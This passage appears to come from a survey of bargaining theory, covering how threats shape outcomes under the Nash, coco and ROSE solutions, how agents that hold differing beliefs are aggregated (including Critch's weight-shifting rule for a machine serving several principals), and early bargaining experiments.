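up to her maximum of 12. Suppose Ann can arrange for a failed negotiation to end in a quarrel worth (−1, −3) instead of (0, 0). Her share under the Nash solution rises from 8 to 10.5. It also rises from 6.86 to 7.54 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and from 5.33 to 6.67 under the egalitarian one. In each case they reach a deal, and the quarrel never happens.

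More generally, if a quarrel would lower Ann's utility by c and Ben's by h, threatening it raises her Nash share by h − c/2. One unit of Ben's utility trades for two of Ann's along this frontier, so the threat benefits Ann whenever c is less than 2h.

Van Damme and Lang (2022) write in *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* that, under all the major solutions, a rise in an agent's disagreement payoff moves the outcome in that agent's favour or leaves it unchanged. They connect this with the advice in *Getting to Yes*, a well-known guide to negotiation, that bargainers should improve their best alternative to an agreement. Worsening the other side's alternative can be just as effective, though it is less innocent than improving one's own.

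### Choosing threats before bargaining

Nash's original theory took the disagreement point as given. In Nash (1953), *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, the agents determine it themselves. Each first commits to a threat, a strategy it will carry out if they fail to agree. The payoffs from the two threats become the disagreement point, and the agents then apply the Nash solution. Since both know this, each picks the threat that leads to the best final deal for itself.

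The calculation becomes simple if the agents can pay each other and each values every dollar equally. The frontier is then a straight line along which a dollar lost by one agent is a dollar gained by the other, and every standard symmetric solution splits the gain over disagreement equally. If the best joint total is M and the threats would give Ann s and Ben t, Ann ends up with

s + (M − s − t)/2 = M/2 + (s − t)/2.

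The threats don't affect M, so Ann wants s − t to be as large as possible and Ben wants it as small as possible. Choosing threats is therefore a zero-sum game. Every finite zero-sum game has a value, which is an average payoff that one player can guarantee and the other can stop that player from exceeding.

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, call the result the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value. Each agent gets half the best joint total, plus (for one agent) or minus (for the other) half the value of the zero-sum game over the difference in their payoffs. They point out that the solutions Nash, Raiffa and others proposed for games with chosen threats all give the same outcome when side payments are possible.

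In a new example, with payoffs in dollars, Ann and Ben get (5, 5) by default, but Ann alone can choose an act that gives (4, −2) instead. The best total is 10, which the coco value first splits equally. Ann's payoff exceeds Ben's by 0 under the default and by 6 under the harmful act, so she threatens the act, and half of that 6 is added to her share and subtracted from Ben's. The coco value is therefore (8, 2). Ann takes the default and Ben pays her $3 because she could have chosen the harmful act, even though it would have left her $1 worse off.

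### Two hot-dog vendors

Kalai and Kalai's own example is less sinister. Two hot-dog vendors each choose between the airport, with a demand of 40 hot dogs a day, and the beach, with a demand of 100. If they choose the same place, they split the customers there. Vendor 1 makes $1 on each hot dog and Vendor 2 makes $2.

| | Vendor 2 at the airport | Vendor 2 at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor 1 at the airport | (20, 40) | (40, 200) |
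| Vendor 1 at the beach | (100, 80) | (50, 100) |

The vendors earn the most together, 240, when Vendor 1 is at the airport and Vendor 2 is at the beach. In the zero-sum game over the difference between their earnings, both go to the beach, where Vendor 2 earns 50 more than Vendor 1. The coco value gives each vendor half of the 240, then shifts half of the 50 from Vendor 1 to Vendor 2, so Vendor 1 gets 120 − 25 = 95 and Vendor 2 gets 120 + 25 = 145. Vendor 1 earns 40 at the airport, so Vendor 2 pays Vendor 1 the remaining 55.

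The side payment affects efficiency as well as fairness. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) uses different numbers, and Vendor 1 is the more profitable vendor. Without side payments, the vendors toss a coin for the beach under the Nash solution, and their expected payoffs are (420, 140). With side payments, Vendor 1 always takes the beach and they get (440, 240).

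In the first version, the beach is also where each vendor would go without a deal, since each earns more there wherever the other goes. Neither has to threaten anything against its own interest. Ann, by contrast, would choose her harmful act only to influence Ben. The coco value treats the two cases alike, and most of the argument over threats is about whether it should.

### The axioms behind the coco value

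For games without private information, Kalai and Kalai give five axioms that only the coco value satisfies:

- The agents achieve the highest possible total.
- If one agent's payoff is higher than the other's in every outcome, so is its value.
- Adding a constant to an agent's payoffs adds the same constant to its value.
- Adding a strategy that merely mixes existing ones changes nothing.
- Gaining a strategy never lowers an agent's value.

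We can follow the proof in Ann's case. Subtracting 8 from Ann's payoffs and 2 from Ben's turns the default into (−3, 3), the harmful act into (−4, −4) and the coco value into (0, 0). Suppose Ben gains a new option that yields (0, 0) whatever Ann does, and Ann loses the default. She then never gets less than Ben, so her value is at least as high as his, and since the best total is 0, her value is at least 0. Giving her back the default can't lower her value. Removing Ben's new option can't lower it either, because Ben doesn't benefit from losing an option and the best total is still 0. The same argument with the roles exchanged shows that Ben also gets at least 0. Both therefore get exactly 0, which is (8, 2) on the original scale.

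The argument depends mostly on the last axiom. Kalai and Kalai acknowledge that it fails when agents play without an agreement, but they think an arbitrator should reward agents for revealing options, or at least not punish them, since this helps to achieve the highest total. That is a good reason to reward Ann for revealing a profitable new plan, but a poor one to reward her for revealing the harmful act, since no efficient agreement will use that act.

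According to the encyclopedia article *Cooperative-competitive value*, the economist Shiran Rachmilevitch found that the coco axioms become inconsistent for more than two players if we add a mild requirement about dummy players. Rachmilevitch (2025), *A coco theory for cooperative bargaining*, splits bargaining solutions into cooperative and competitive parts in a similar way, derives a coco axiom from this split, and proves that the Nash solution is the only scale-invariant solution that satisfies it. This supports the Nash solution for dividing gains once there is a disagreement point, but it doesn't settle whether Ann's threat should move that point.

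### Would Ben pay?

The argument for counting threats is that agents with the power to do harm won't accept a rule that ignores that power. If Ann commits to the harmful act unless Ben gives her 3, and Ben knows this, he can either agree and keep 2 or refuse and get −2.

Kalai and Kalai describe a procedure that leads to this result without forcing anyone to take part. Each agent says whether it will participate and commits to an action it will take if either declines. If both participate, they share the total equally and then adjust the shares according to the actions they committed to. When Ann has committed to the harmful act, Ben does better by participating.

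However, Kalai and Kalai also prove that every equilibrium of the original game is also an equilibrium of the procedure, in which both players decline. If Ann and Ben both expect to decline, she chooses the default and Ben keeps his 5. So the procedure makes (8, 2) possible, but it doesn't show that Ben has to accept it. Kalai and Kalai say they aren't trying to describe how people behave.

The prediction also depends on Ann's ability to commit to her threat. Houba and Bolt (1997), in *Strategic bargaining in the variable threat game*, modelled the negotiation as alternating offers, both with and without commitment to threats. They could reproduce the results of the standard models only by adding assumptions, which they took to be implicit in the standard analysis. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, give Nash's approach a firmer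 foundation and argue that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in repeated games. This makes sense for partners who meet often, since Ann may be willing to lose 1 today if Ben will give her 3 on every later occasion, but it doesn't help her if they meet only once.

### The incentive to invent new harms

In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, a forum post, Diffractor accepts the coco value's result for the hot-dog vendors but objects to its effects when agents can develop new options. Suppose you invent a weapon that you don't care about using and that the other agent would pay $1,000 to avoid. The coco value then entitles you to $500. Everyone therefore has a reason to acquire such weapons, if only to influence negotiations.

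If Ben acquires the same power as Ann and can spend 1 to lower her payoff by 7, their threats cancel and the coco value returns to (5, 5). Both have then paid for the power to harm each other and are no better off than if neither had it.

Diffractor traces the problem to the axiom that extra options never hurt an agent. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and each hopes that the other will swerve. A driver whose car has no steering wheel does well, because any sensible opponent swerves. If we add a steering wheel, the opponent can demand that this driver swerve some of the time. An extra option can therefore make an agent worse off, so the proof above fails at the step where Ann gets the default back. Ben might well pay Ann if the harmful act were all she could do, but it doesn't follow that he should pay when she has a better option.

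Diffractor suggests using a correlated equilibrium as the fallback. This is a joint plan, possibly guided by a shared random signal, in which each agent's best response to the other is to follow the plan. Ann's only best response is the default, so the fallback is (5, 5) and Ben pays nothing. The vendors both go to the beach, so they still get (95, 145). This separates Ann's threat from ordinary competition, as we might have hoped. But many games, including Chicken, have a whole range of correlated equilibria, and Diffractor has no principled way to choose among them or to extend the idea to larger groups.

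One commenter replied that if agents are free to commit to any policy, going straight in Chicken may be the best policy when bargaining fails, so a threat of this kind isn't absurd. The commenter also noted that Ann could get around the rule by changing her preferences before the negotiation. If she came to enjoy the harmful act enough to prefer it to the default, it would become her best response and Ben would have to pay. The commenter suggested using whatever actually happens when bargaining breaks down as the fallback, but we can't observe the outcome of a conflict that the agents avoid, so we would have to look at cases where agreement failed.

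### The ROSE value

The ROSE value (random-order surplus extraction), proposed later in the same series of posts, keeps much of the coco formula but measures strength differently. In the simplest case, one agent acts and the other can only pay. The payer offers just enough to persuade the acting agent to choose the option with the highest total. Ann would choose the default anyway, and it already gives the highest total, so Ben owes her nothing and they get (5, 5).

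When both agents can act, an imagined coin toss decides which has the initiative. That agent commits to an action, assuming the other will act in its own interest, and then pays the other just enough to switch to the response with the highest total payoff. The other agent then proposes the best joint plan overall, giving the agent with the initiative as much as it could have extracted and keeping the rest. The ROSE value is the average of the results for the two orders.

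In the vendor example, if Vendor 1 has the initiative, it commits to the beach. Vendor 2 could earn 100 by joining it there, but the total would be 180 if Vendor 2 went to the airport, so Vendor 1 can extract the difference of 80. Vendor 2 then proposes the best plan, worth 240, and keeps the remaining 160. If Vendor 2 has the initiative, it commits to the beach. Vendor 1 could earn 50 there, so it gets 50 and Vendor 2 keeps 190. Averaged over the two cases, Vendor 1 gets 65 and Vendor 2 gets 175.

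Vendor 1 gets 30 less under the ROSE value than under the coco value, although it would have gone to the beach anyway. The ROSE value gives it less credit for the damage its competition does to Vendor 2, so a rule that resists threats can also give less to an agent who isn't making one.

The ROSE value stays the same if each agent gets a button that destroys some of anyone's utility, including its own, at no cost and whatever else the agents do. This holds however powerful the buttons are. The amount Ann can extract is the best total minus what Ben would get by looking after himself, and destroying 10 of Ben's utility lowers both by 10, so the difference doesn't change. For the case where one agent acts and the other pays, the proposal's author proves that no other value satisfies five axioms, including indifference to such buttons. The author is less satisfied with the axioms needed for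 a similar proof when both agents can act.

One commenter asked how an honest baker could make a living under this rule. Once Bob has baked some bread, he can give it to Alice or throw it away, and if he doesn't mind which, she only has to pay him a cent. The commenter suggested agreeing on a price before baking. If the ingredients cost $1, Alice can commit to paying $1.01. If there is only a 50% chance that she will want the bread, she can commit to paying $2.02 when she does.

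The coco value would have Alice pay half of what the bread is worth to her, because it treats throwing the bread away as a threat. The payoffs alone don't distinguish withholding a benefit from doing harm, though most people would say that a baker who withholds bread isn't threatening anyone. The result also depends on how we model the sale. If a widget is worth $5 to its owner and $13 to a buyer, and both must approve the price, the ROSE value sets the price at $9. If the owner decides whether to hand the widget over and the buyer can only pay, the price is barely above $5.

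### Several solutions to one bargaining problem

In a pure bargaining problem without money, the ROSE method uses two lines to find points on the frontier. One is a vertical line at the most Ann can get without pushing Ben below his disagreement utility, and the other is a horizontal line at the most Ben can get without pushing Ann below hers. A frontier point is a ROSE point if some line that touches the feasible set there has the point midway between where it meets the vertical line and where it meets the horizontal one. On Ann and Ben's usual frontier, this gives (6, 5), the same as random dictatorship.

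The quarrel at (−1, −3) that helped Ann under the other rules has no effect here, because it doesn't change the most either agent can get. The disagreement point matters only when it limits what an agent can ask for. If Ben could get 3 without a deal, Ann could ask for at most 10, and the ROSE point would move to (5, 5.5).

Ray and Vohra (2024) take a related position on groups whose members can threaten to leave and cooperate among themselves. They treat what such a group could get on its own as a constraint on the agreement, but they don't subtract it when they measure the gains. A threat can therefore rule out some deals without changing the baseline for measuring gains.

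Unlike the Nash solution, the ROSE method can return several answers. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's problem, where the options are worth (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1) to the two agents, the ROSE points are (0.5, 0.79), (0.7, 0.7) and (0.79, 0.5). Each is at least as good for both agents as tossing a coin to decide who chooses, but the agents disagree about which to pick.

The author suggests bargaining again, with each agent's new fallback set to the utility it gets at its worst ROSE point. Here the fallback becomes (0.5, 0.5), and the new ROSE points give each agent at least 0.64. The next two rounds raise this minimum to 0.68 and then to nearly 0.70, so the agents approach the compromise.

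A commenter objected that the process never quite reaches the frontier, so one obstinate agent could still threaten to ruin everything unless it gets the last small gain. The author answered that each completed round raises the fallback, so breaking off late loses little, and that an agent can at least make sure a bully doesn't benefit. The commenter asked how an agent could do that when nobody can leave the game. The author also hasn't proved that the process works in general, particularly for more than two agents.

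### Threats with conditions attached

The buttons in the main result do the same damage whatever the other agent does. Real threats are usually conditional, and the ROSE value doesn't fully resist those. Suppose Ben can share, which gives Ann and Ben (5, 5), or yield, which gives them (9, 1). The ROSE value is (5, 5), and an ordinary button that lowers Ben's payoff by 10 whichever he chooses doesn't change it. Now suppose Ann can instead impose that loss only if Ben shares, so that sharing gives (5, −5). With the initiative, she can now extract 9 instead of 5, because Ben's best response is to yield. Without it, she still gets 5. The ROSE value becomes (7, 3).

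Making the penalty a hundred times larger would gain Ann nothing more, since Ben already prefers to yield. The author considers this a big improvement on the coco value because the reward depends on what the threat could win for the person making it, not on how much harm it could do. In a later comment, the author reported a different method that provably avoids the problem but still needs a lot of work.

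Another commenter doubted that we should want to resist every conditional threat. If you could break into my house and steal my gold, my ability to defend it is a conditional threat against you, and you shouldn't ignore it. Under the ROSE value, if you could make better use of the gold, I would give it to you and you would pay me what I could have made from it myself. That seems fair. But it would be hard to write a rule that kept this protection and ignored Ann's threat, because both work by making certain choices worse for the other side. To tell them apart, we have to know who is entitled to the gold.

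### When fallbacks are private

So far Ann and Ben have known each other's fallbacks. Van Damme and Lang consider two agents who each know how much the other values every possible deal, but not how bad disagreement would be for the other. They assume everybody knows that some deal is better for both agents than disagreement, and look for rules that always reach an efficient deal and give nobody a reason to lie.

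They prove that if the frontier is straight and every combination of fallbacks is possible, an agent's expected utility under such a rule can't depend on its own fallback. In one of their examples, a dollar must go entirely to one of two people, who get 25 cents each if they can't agree. If each knew how risk-averse the other was, all the standard solutions would give the more cautious person a better chance of the dollar, because the safe 25 cents is worth more to that person. If their risk aversion is private, and both clearly prefer a fair coin toss to disagreement, any symmetric and efficient rule must use the coin toss.

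The same thing would happen to Ann and Ben. Suppose her fallback is worth 1 or 3 to her and his is worth 3 or 4 to him. If the fallbacks are known, the Nash solution gives Ann between 4.5 and 6.5, depending on what they are. If the fallbacks are private, Ann always claims hers is worth 3 and Ben always claims his is worth 4, since they will reach a deal either way and nobody will check. Ann then gets 5.5 and Ben gets 5.25, whatever their true fallbacks are.

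The result also holds when the fallbacks are correlated, if every deal is on a straight frontier. This is less obvious, because if a good fallback for Ann usually means a bad one for Ben, he has some reason to believe her when she says hers is good. But once we rescale the utilities, reporting is a constant-sum game in which each agent can guarantee a fixed share on average, whatever the other does. If Ann expected more than her share when her fallback was good, Ben would on average get less than his, which he can prevent. So she expects the same share whatever her fallback is.

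The theorem has exceptions. When the frontier isn't straight, an efficient rule can depend on correlated fallbacks if each agent has at least three possible types. It can also do so with three agents, or if the agents accept some risk that negotiation fails. Van Damme and Lang doubt that agents should accept this risk, because they would want to renegotiate whenever the rule required them to walk away from a good deal.

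This weakens the case for letting fallbacks shape the deal, since Ann and Ben may have to choose between a rule that responds to their fallbacks and one that never wastes the gain. But the theorem covers only what each agent privately knows about its own fallback. Ann's harmful act is public, and Ben knows what it would do to both of them, so the theorem is not a reason to keep that threat from shaping the deal.

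### Deciding which threats count

Part of this dispute is about facts. To predict the outcome, we would need to know who can make commitments, and when. If Ann can bind herself first, Ben does best to pay her, and the outcome is (8, 2). If Ben can bind himself first never to pay, Ann does best to take the default, (5, 5), because carrying out her threat would leave her 1 worse off. If the agents' powers to do harm are fixed, counting threats only shifts the gain from one agent to the other, but if they can buy weapons, it also leads them to waste money doing so.

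A useful test is to ask what each agent would do if it couldn't influence the other's decision. Vendor 1 would still go to the beach, so that belongs in the fallback. Ann would take the default, so her harmful act doesn't belong there. The test fails for a baker who doesn't mind whether he gives his bread away or bins it, and it would reward Ann if she really enjoyed hurting Ben. In those cases, the agents have to decide what each is entitled to before they bargain, because the payoffs don't determine this.

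Ann and Ben are most likely to agree to ignore threats before either knows who will be able to threaten the other. If threats count, each has an equal chance of losing 3 or gaining 3, so each expects 5 under either rule, and ignoring threats saves the cost of weapons. Once Ann can carry out the harmful act and commit to doing so, she expects 8 if threats count and 5 if they don't, so Ben will find it much harder to get her to agree to ignore them.

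## What happens when the agents also disagree about facts

Ann and Ben have so far agreed on every probability that matters to their deal. Harsanyi's theorem relies on such agreement, and Pivato and Tchouante (2024) note that it applies in fewer situations because it assumes known, objective probabilities.

Suppose Ann puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.8 and Ben puts it at 0.4. The weather doesn't affect how much either of them values each plan, but they can still agree to carry out Ann's favourite plan if it rains and Ben's if it stays dry. Ann expects 0.8 × 12 = 9.6 from this deal, and Ben expects 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 8 = 5.6. Both expect more than they would get under the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky or egalitarian solution.

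### Why fixed weights can't produce the bet

A joint agent with fixed weights and its own probability for rain sees the bet as a lottery between the two plans, so it can't prefer the bet to both of them. With weights of 1 to 2, it is indifferent between the bet and the Nash lottery, although Ann and Ben both prefer the bet.

It might still carry out the bet by using the weather to break its tie. Critch closes this loophole with an example about a cake. Alice and Bob each get a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the robot dividing the cake will see it as red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that the robot will see it as green. If Alice gets the whole cake on red and Bob gets it on green, each expects 27, which is more than the 20 from splitting the cake.

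A robot with fixed weights halves the cake if Alice's share of the weight is between one third and two thirds. It gives Bob the whole cake if her share is lower and Alice the whole cake if it is higher. At exactly one third, it may either halve the cake or give it all to Bob, so Alice gets at most 20. At exactly two thirds, Bob likewise gets at most 20. No fixed weights therefore give both of them 27.

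### The impossibility results

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, proved that a group must take its beliefs from a single member under any decision procedure that meets three conditions. The procedure must derive the group's beliefs only from its members' beliefs and its values only from their values, adopt any belief that all members share, and guarantee Pareto optimality.

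Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, found similar results without considering how the group's beliefs would change if its members' beliefs changed. His *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* gives the two-agent version. Suppose the agents have different probabilities, and neither's utility function is a rescaled or reversed copy of the other's. A joint agent that maximises expected utility and follows their shared strict preferences must then copy one agent's beliefs and utilities entirely. If it must also prefer any change that helps one agent without hurting the other, no such joint agent exists.

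The rain example shows why. By Harsanyi's argument, the joint agent's value for any deal must be a weighted sum of what Ann and Ben each expect from it. If the weights are equal, Ann's utility is multiplied by 0.8 and Ben's by 0.4 in rain, and by 0.2 and 0.6 in dry weather. The joint agent must weight their utilities 2 to 1 in rain and 1 to 3 in dry weather, but an agent whose utility function ignores the weather uses the same ratio in both. Changing the starting weights doesn't help, because the ratio in rain is always six times the ratio in dry weather unless one of the weights is zero.

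### Agreement for opposite reasons

One requirement has to be dropped, and Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that it should be the duty to follow every unanimous preference. In his example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its fast-growing neighbour. One group expects the bridge to end the old way of life and welcomes that, while the other expects it to bring a little convenience without changing that way of life. Mongin calls such agreement spurious and thinks it gives an outside body no reason to fund the bridge.

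He argues that an observer needs reasons, and that a bare preference isn't one. The observer can use the reasons behind people's preferences, but here those reasons conflict. The bridge may still be a good idea, but the observer can't justify it by pointing to the agreement.

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) describes two gentlemen who agree to a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5, and each is at least 85 per cent sure that he will win. Both prefer the duel, but only because at least one of them badly overestimates his chance of winning.

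Gilboa and his co-authors require the group to respect unanimous indifference between options only when all members agree on the probabilities of the options' outcomes. This is enough to make the group's utility function a weighted sum of its members' utility functions, and its probabilities a weighted average of theirs. If Ann and Ben count equally in that average, their joint agent puts the chance of rain at 0.6. It keeps its weights fixed and expects no gain from their bet.

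Averaging beliefs can go wrong when people have seen different evidence. In an example from Mongin, two people each draw a ball from an urn and put it back, and neither sees the other's ball. If one ball in ten is white and both draw white, each is 90 per cent sure that the other drew black, and so that the number of white balls drawn is odd. Averaging their opinions gives the same 90 per cent confidence, but an observer who hears both opinions and knows how they arose can work out that both balls were white, so the number is even.

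Averaging probabilities can also give different results depending on whether the agents average before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose Ann and Ben agree that a falling barometer is three times as likely before rain as before dry weather. If it falls, Ann's probability of rain rises to 0.92 and Ben's to 0.67, which average 0.79. But updating their earlier average of 0.6 gives 0.82. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) shows that a group which must also update by Bayes' rule has to combine beliefs geometrically, while still combining values linearly. Ann and Ben would multiply their odds on rain and take the square root, which gives a probability of 0.62 before the barometer falls and 0.83 afterwards, whether they combine their beliefs before or after updating.

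### Weights that follow the evidence

Critch keeps unanimity but drops the fixed weights. He considers a machine that acts on behalf of several people or institutions, its principals, and asks which policies are Pareto optimal when each principal judges them by its own beliefs. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) is a later version of this work.

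By the supporting-line argument, a Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of Ann's expected utility by her own beliefs and Ben's by his. Suppose a hidden coin is tossed at the start, with a chance of heads equal to Ann's share of the weight. If it lands heads, the world works as Ann believes and only her utility counts, and if it lands tails, the same holds for Ben. A policy's expected utility in this problem equals the weighted sum, so the Pareto-optimal policies are those that are best for some chance of heads.

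An agent facing a hidden coin uses Bayes' rule to learn about it from observations. It multiplies the chance of heads by how probable the observation is if the coin landed heads, and does the same for tails. In the original problem, this means multiplying each principal's weight by how probable the machine's observation was under that principal's beliefs. The machine also uses each principal's own beliefs to estimate how well an action will serve that principal.

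With equal starting weights, Ann and Ben's bet follows directly:

| Observation | Ann's weight | Ben's weight | Ratio | Weighted sums for Ann's and Ben's favourites | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 : 1 | 14 and 8 | Ann's favourite |
| Rain | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | 2 : 1 | 26 and 8 | Ann's favourite |
| No rain | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | 1 : 3 | 18 and 24 | Ben's favourite |

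Ann and Ben each expect to gain influence. Ann thinks she will probably end up with two-thirds of the weight, and Ben thinks he will probably end up with three-quarters. Averaging over the possible outcomes, each expects a share of 58 per cent. If they agreed on the probability of every observation, the ratio of their weights would never change.

The effect compounds over repeated predictions. Suppose Ann and Ben give these same probabilities for each of ten days, regardless of the weather on the other days. The weights end up at about 28 to 1 in Ann's favour if it rains on eight days, and about 46 to 1 in Ben's favour if it rains on four. An agent that gave zero probability to something that then happens permanently loses all its weight.

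### Whether the loser has a complaint

One argument for the arrangement is that both agents accept it beforehand, and any other would leave at least one of them expecting less. Critch stresses that the shift in weights follows from Pareto optimality and isn't an extra assumption about who deserves what. If both agents would welcome a further bet and the machine could settle it, the machine's policy isn't yet Pareto optimal.

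But the gain exists only while each of them uses their own probability. If the real chance of rain is q, the bet is worth 12q to Ann and 8 − 6q to Ben, which is a point on their usual frontier. Compared with the Nash solution, Ann gains at Ben's expense if q is above two-thirds, and Ben gains at Ann's expense if q is below it. The cake bet is worse, because it gives Alice and Bob a total of 30 when halving the cake would give them 40. Both examples illustrate Mongin's objection, which seems strongest where the bet destroys something.

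The penalty can also be out of proportion to the mistake. Ann gave a dry day a 1 in 5 chance, so a dry day doesn't show that her forecast was unreasonable. Yet after one, she has less say over every decision the machine makes, including those unrelated to the weather. She will then want to renegotiate, so the agreement has to bind her, as a lottery has to bind its loser. Critch acknowledges that his theorem also doesn't account for what each party could get without a deal.

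He also acknowledges that it doesn't make the agents honest. Here, Ann does best by understating her confidence in rain. If she reports 0.65, the weights after a dry day are 0.35 for her and 0.6 for Ben. Ben then has less than twice her weight, so the machine picks her favourite whether or not it rains, and she gets 12.

### Paying with weight

Ann and Ben could bet money instead. If Ben pays Ann $40 when it rains and she pays him $60 when it doesn't, each expects to gain $20. Whoever loses the bet loses money but has as much say as before.

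The forum post *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* compares money and weight as currencies. In its main example, Alice can exchange each token for a cent and Bob can exchange each for $10 million. If they can only divide the tokens, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions give each of them half. If they can also pay each other, Bob should take every token and share the money. The post suggests that agents without money could give each other weight instead, and it interprets Critch's result as a series of bets in which the agents stake weight.

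Weight is hard to trade because its value depends on the decisions still to come. On her usual frontier, Ann gains nothing if the weights move from 1:1 to 2:1, since she gets her favourite either way, but she loses everything if they move from 1:1 to 1:3. Money is easier to divide, but two nations that share one powerful machine may own nothing else that matters as much as control over it. Critch suggests that Ann could also give up some of her weight in exchange for evidence that Ben has seen and she hasn't.

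Differences in belief don't always create something to trade. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, studies agents in distant parts of the universe who can't communicate but cooperate because each agent's choice is evidence about what similar agents choose. The less likely each type thinks it is to meet the other, the less it expects to gain from cooperating. In one model, the gains shrink roughly with the square of that probability. These agents disagree about whether there is anyone to trade with, and they share no observation that could settle a bet.

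### Treating beliefs as part of the utility function

Another proposal replaces each agent's separate beliefs and utilities with a single function that combines how likely the agent thinks an outcome is with how much it wants that outcome. The joint agent adds these functions with fixed weights. Ann's value for her favourite in rain becomes 0.8 × 12 = 9.6, and Ben's value for the same outcome is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8.

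| | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's favourite | 9.6 + 0.8 = 10.4 | 2.4 + 1.2 = 3.6 |
| Ben's favourite | 0 + 3.2 = 3.2 | 0 + 4.8 = 4.8 |

The choices are the same as under Critch's rule, but each agent's weight stays fixed. Ann counts for more when it rains because more of her utility is in that case.

Mongin shows that the impossibility disappears in this way whenever utility may depend freely on the state of the world. But the probabilities then lose their meaning. The joint agent's 10.4 could be a probability of 0.5 times a utility of 20.8, or 0.8 times 13, and we can't tell which from its choices. Mongin thinks this gives up too much of the theory to count as a solution. He also examines a stricter system, which recovers the probabilities by using what an agent would prefer if it held certain given probabilities. If the joint agent must respect unanimity there too,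 it again has to copy one agent's relative probabilities, at least for states in which the agents' utilities differ enough.

The proposal suits disagreements that no evidence could settle. It works badly for Ann if she just hadn't seen the forecast, because she would want to correct her 0.8 rather than have the joint agent act on it.

### What the choice depends on

Mongin's objection to spurious agreement applies more strongly to a joint agent that acts as a judge than to one that acts as a contract. He writes about an observer who has to decide what is better for other people. He separates that task from the principle that people may decide matters for themselves, and doubts that spurious agreement is enough to overturn the principle. Ann and Ben are writing their own contract, so his objection has less force against their bet than against a government that cites their agreement as proof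 that the bet is good for them. Mongin also extends the objection to cases without uncertainty, where people accept the same package for opposite reasons. This extension goes too far for contracts, because it would cast doubt on Bill and Jack's swap of a book for a pen.

It also matters why the agents disagree. Critch assumes that each principal knows what the other believes and still doesn't want to revise its own view, which *Servant of Many Masters* calls a "persistent disagreement". This is a demanding assumption because of a theorem by the economist Robert Aumann, which Mongin cites. If two people start from the same probabilities, and their current probabilities are common knowledge between them, the current ones must be equal. Ann and Ben can therefore keep disagreeing in this way only if they started from different probabilities or one of them isn't reasoning as the theorem requires.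 If they disagree only because they have seen different forecasts, they should compare the forecasts before they stake any weight on the weather.

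## What bargaining experiments show about information and fairness

If people bargain as welfarism assumes, two negotiations with the same feasible set and disagreement point should end the same way, whatever the parties know about each other or consider fair. Experimenters have tested this prediction since the 1970s.

*Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) describes an early test by Nydegger and Owen in which 30 pairs of students bargained face to face. Ten pairs divided a dollar, and another ten divided a dollar with one player limited to 60 cents. All twenty pairs split it evenly. The last ten pairs divided 60 poker chips, worth 1 cent each to one player and 2 cents each to the other. All ten gave 40 chips to the player whose chips were worth 1 cent and 20 to the other, so that both earned 40 cents. Scale invariance, symmetry and Pareto optimality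 would together have given each player 30 chips.

Game theorists weren't persuaded, because the experiment treated cents as utilities. Without knowing the players' attitudes to risk, nobody could say what the theory predicted for those pairs.

### Dividing lottery tickets

Roth and Malouf had solved this problem in 1979 with the binary lottery game. Suppose Ann could win $20 and Ben could win $5. They have 100 lottery tickets to divide, and each ticket gives its holder a 1 per cent chance of winning their own prize. If they don't agree before a deadline, both get nothing.

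Ann gets either $20 or nothing. We can set her utility for these at 1 and 0, and then 70 tickets are worth 0.7 to her however she feels about risk. Attitudes to risk only affect choices among three or more outcomes, as Roth (1986) explains in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics*. We can do the same for Ben, so the feasible set is a symmetric triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Any symmetric and Pareto optimal solution gives them 50 tickets each. The size of the prizes shouldn't matter, and neither should whether Ann and Ben know each other's prize.

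They could also aim for equal expected winnings. Ann would then get 20 tickets and Ben 80, so each would win $4 on average.

In the 1979 experiment, the players sat at separate computer terminals and exchanged messages and proposals without knowing who their opponents were. Some pairs knew both prizes, while in other pairs each player knew only their own. Each player played four games against different opponents. The table gives the first player's average lead, in percentage points of the tickets.

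| Prizes (first and second player) | Most tickets the second player could get | Both prizes known (11 pairs) | Only own prize known (8 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 and $1 | 100% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| $1 and $1 | 60% | 1.9 | −1.3 |
| $1.25 and $3.75 | 100% | 34.6 | −2.5 |
| $1.25 and $3.75 | 60% | 21.6 | 2.5 |

Equal expected winnings in the last two games would require a 75 to 25 division, which is a lead of 50 points. The averages of 34.6 and 21.6 combine two kinds of agreement. According to Roth, when the prizes were unequal and both players knew them, agreements tended to cluster around either an equal division of tickets or equal expected winnings.

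In 1981, Roth, Malouf and Murnighan tested whether knowing both prizes had changed agreements simply by giving players more arguments to use. They stated the prizes in chips that had a cash value, and some players knew how many chips their opponent could win but not what those chips were worth. A player with fewer chips could have argued for more tickets, just as a player with the smaller cash prize had done. *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) reports that agreements still stayed close to 50 tickets each, which the experimenters hadn't expected. So the players treated unequal cash prizes, but not unequal numbers of chips, as a reason to depart from an equal split of the tickets.

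### Which axioms the agreements satisfied

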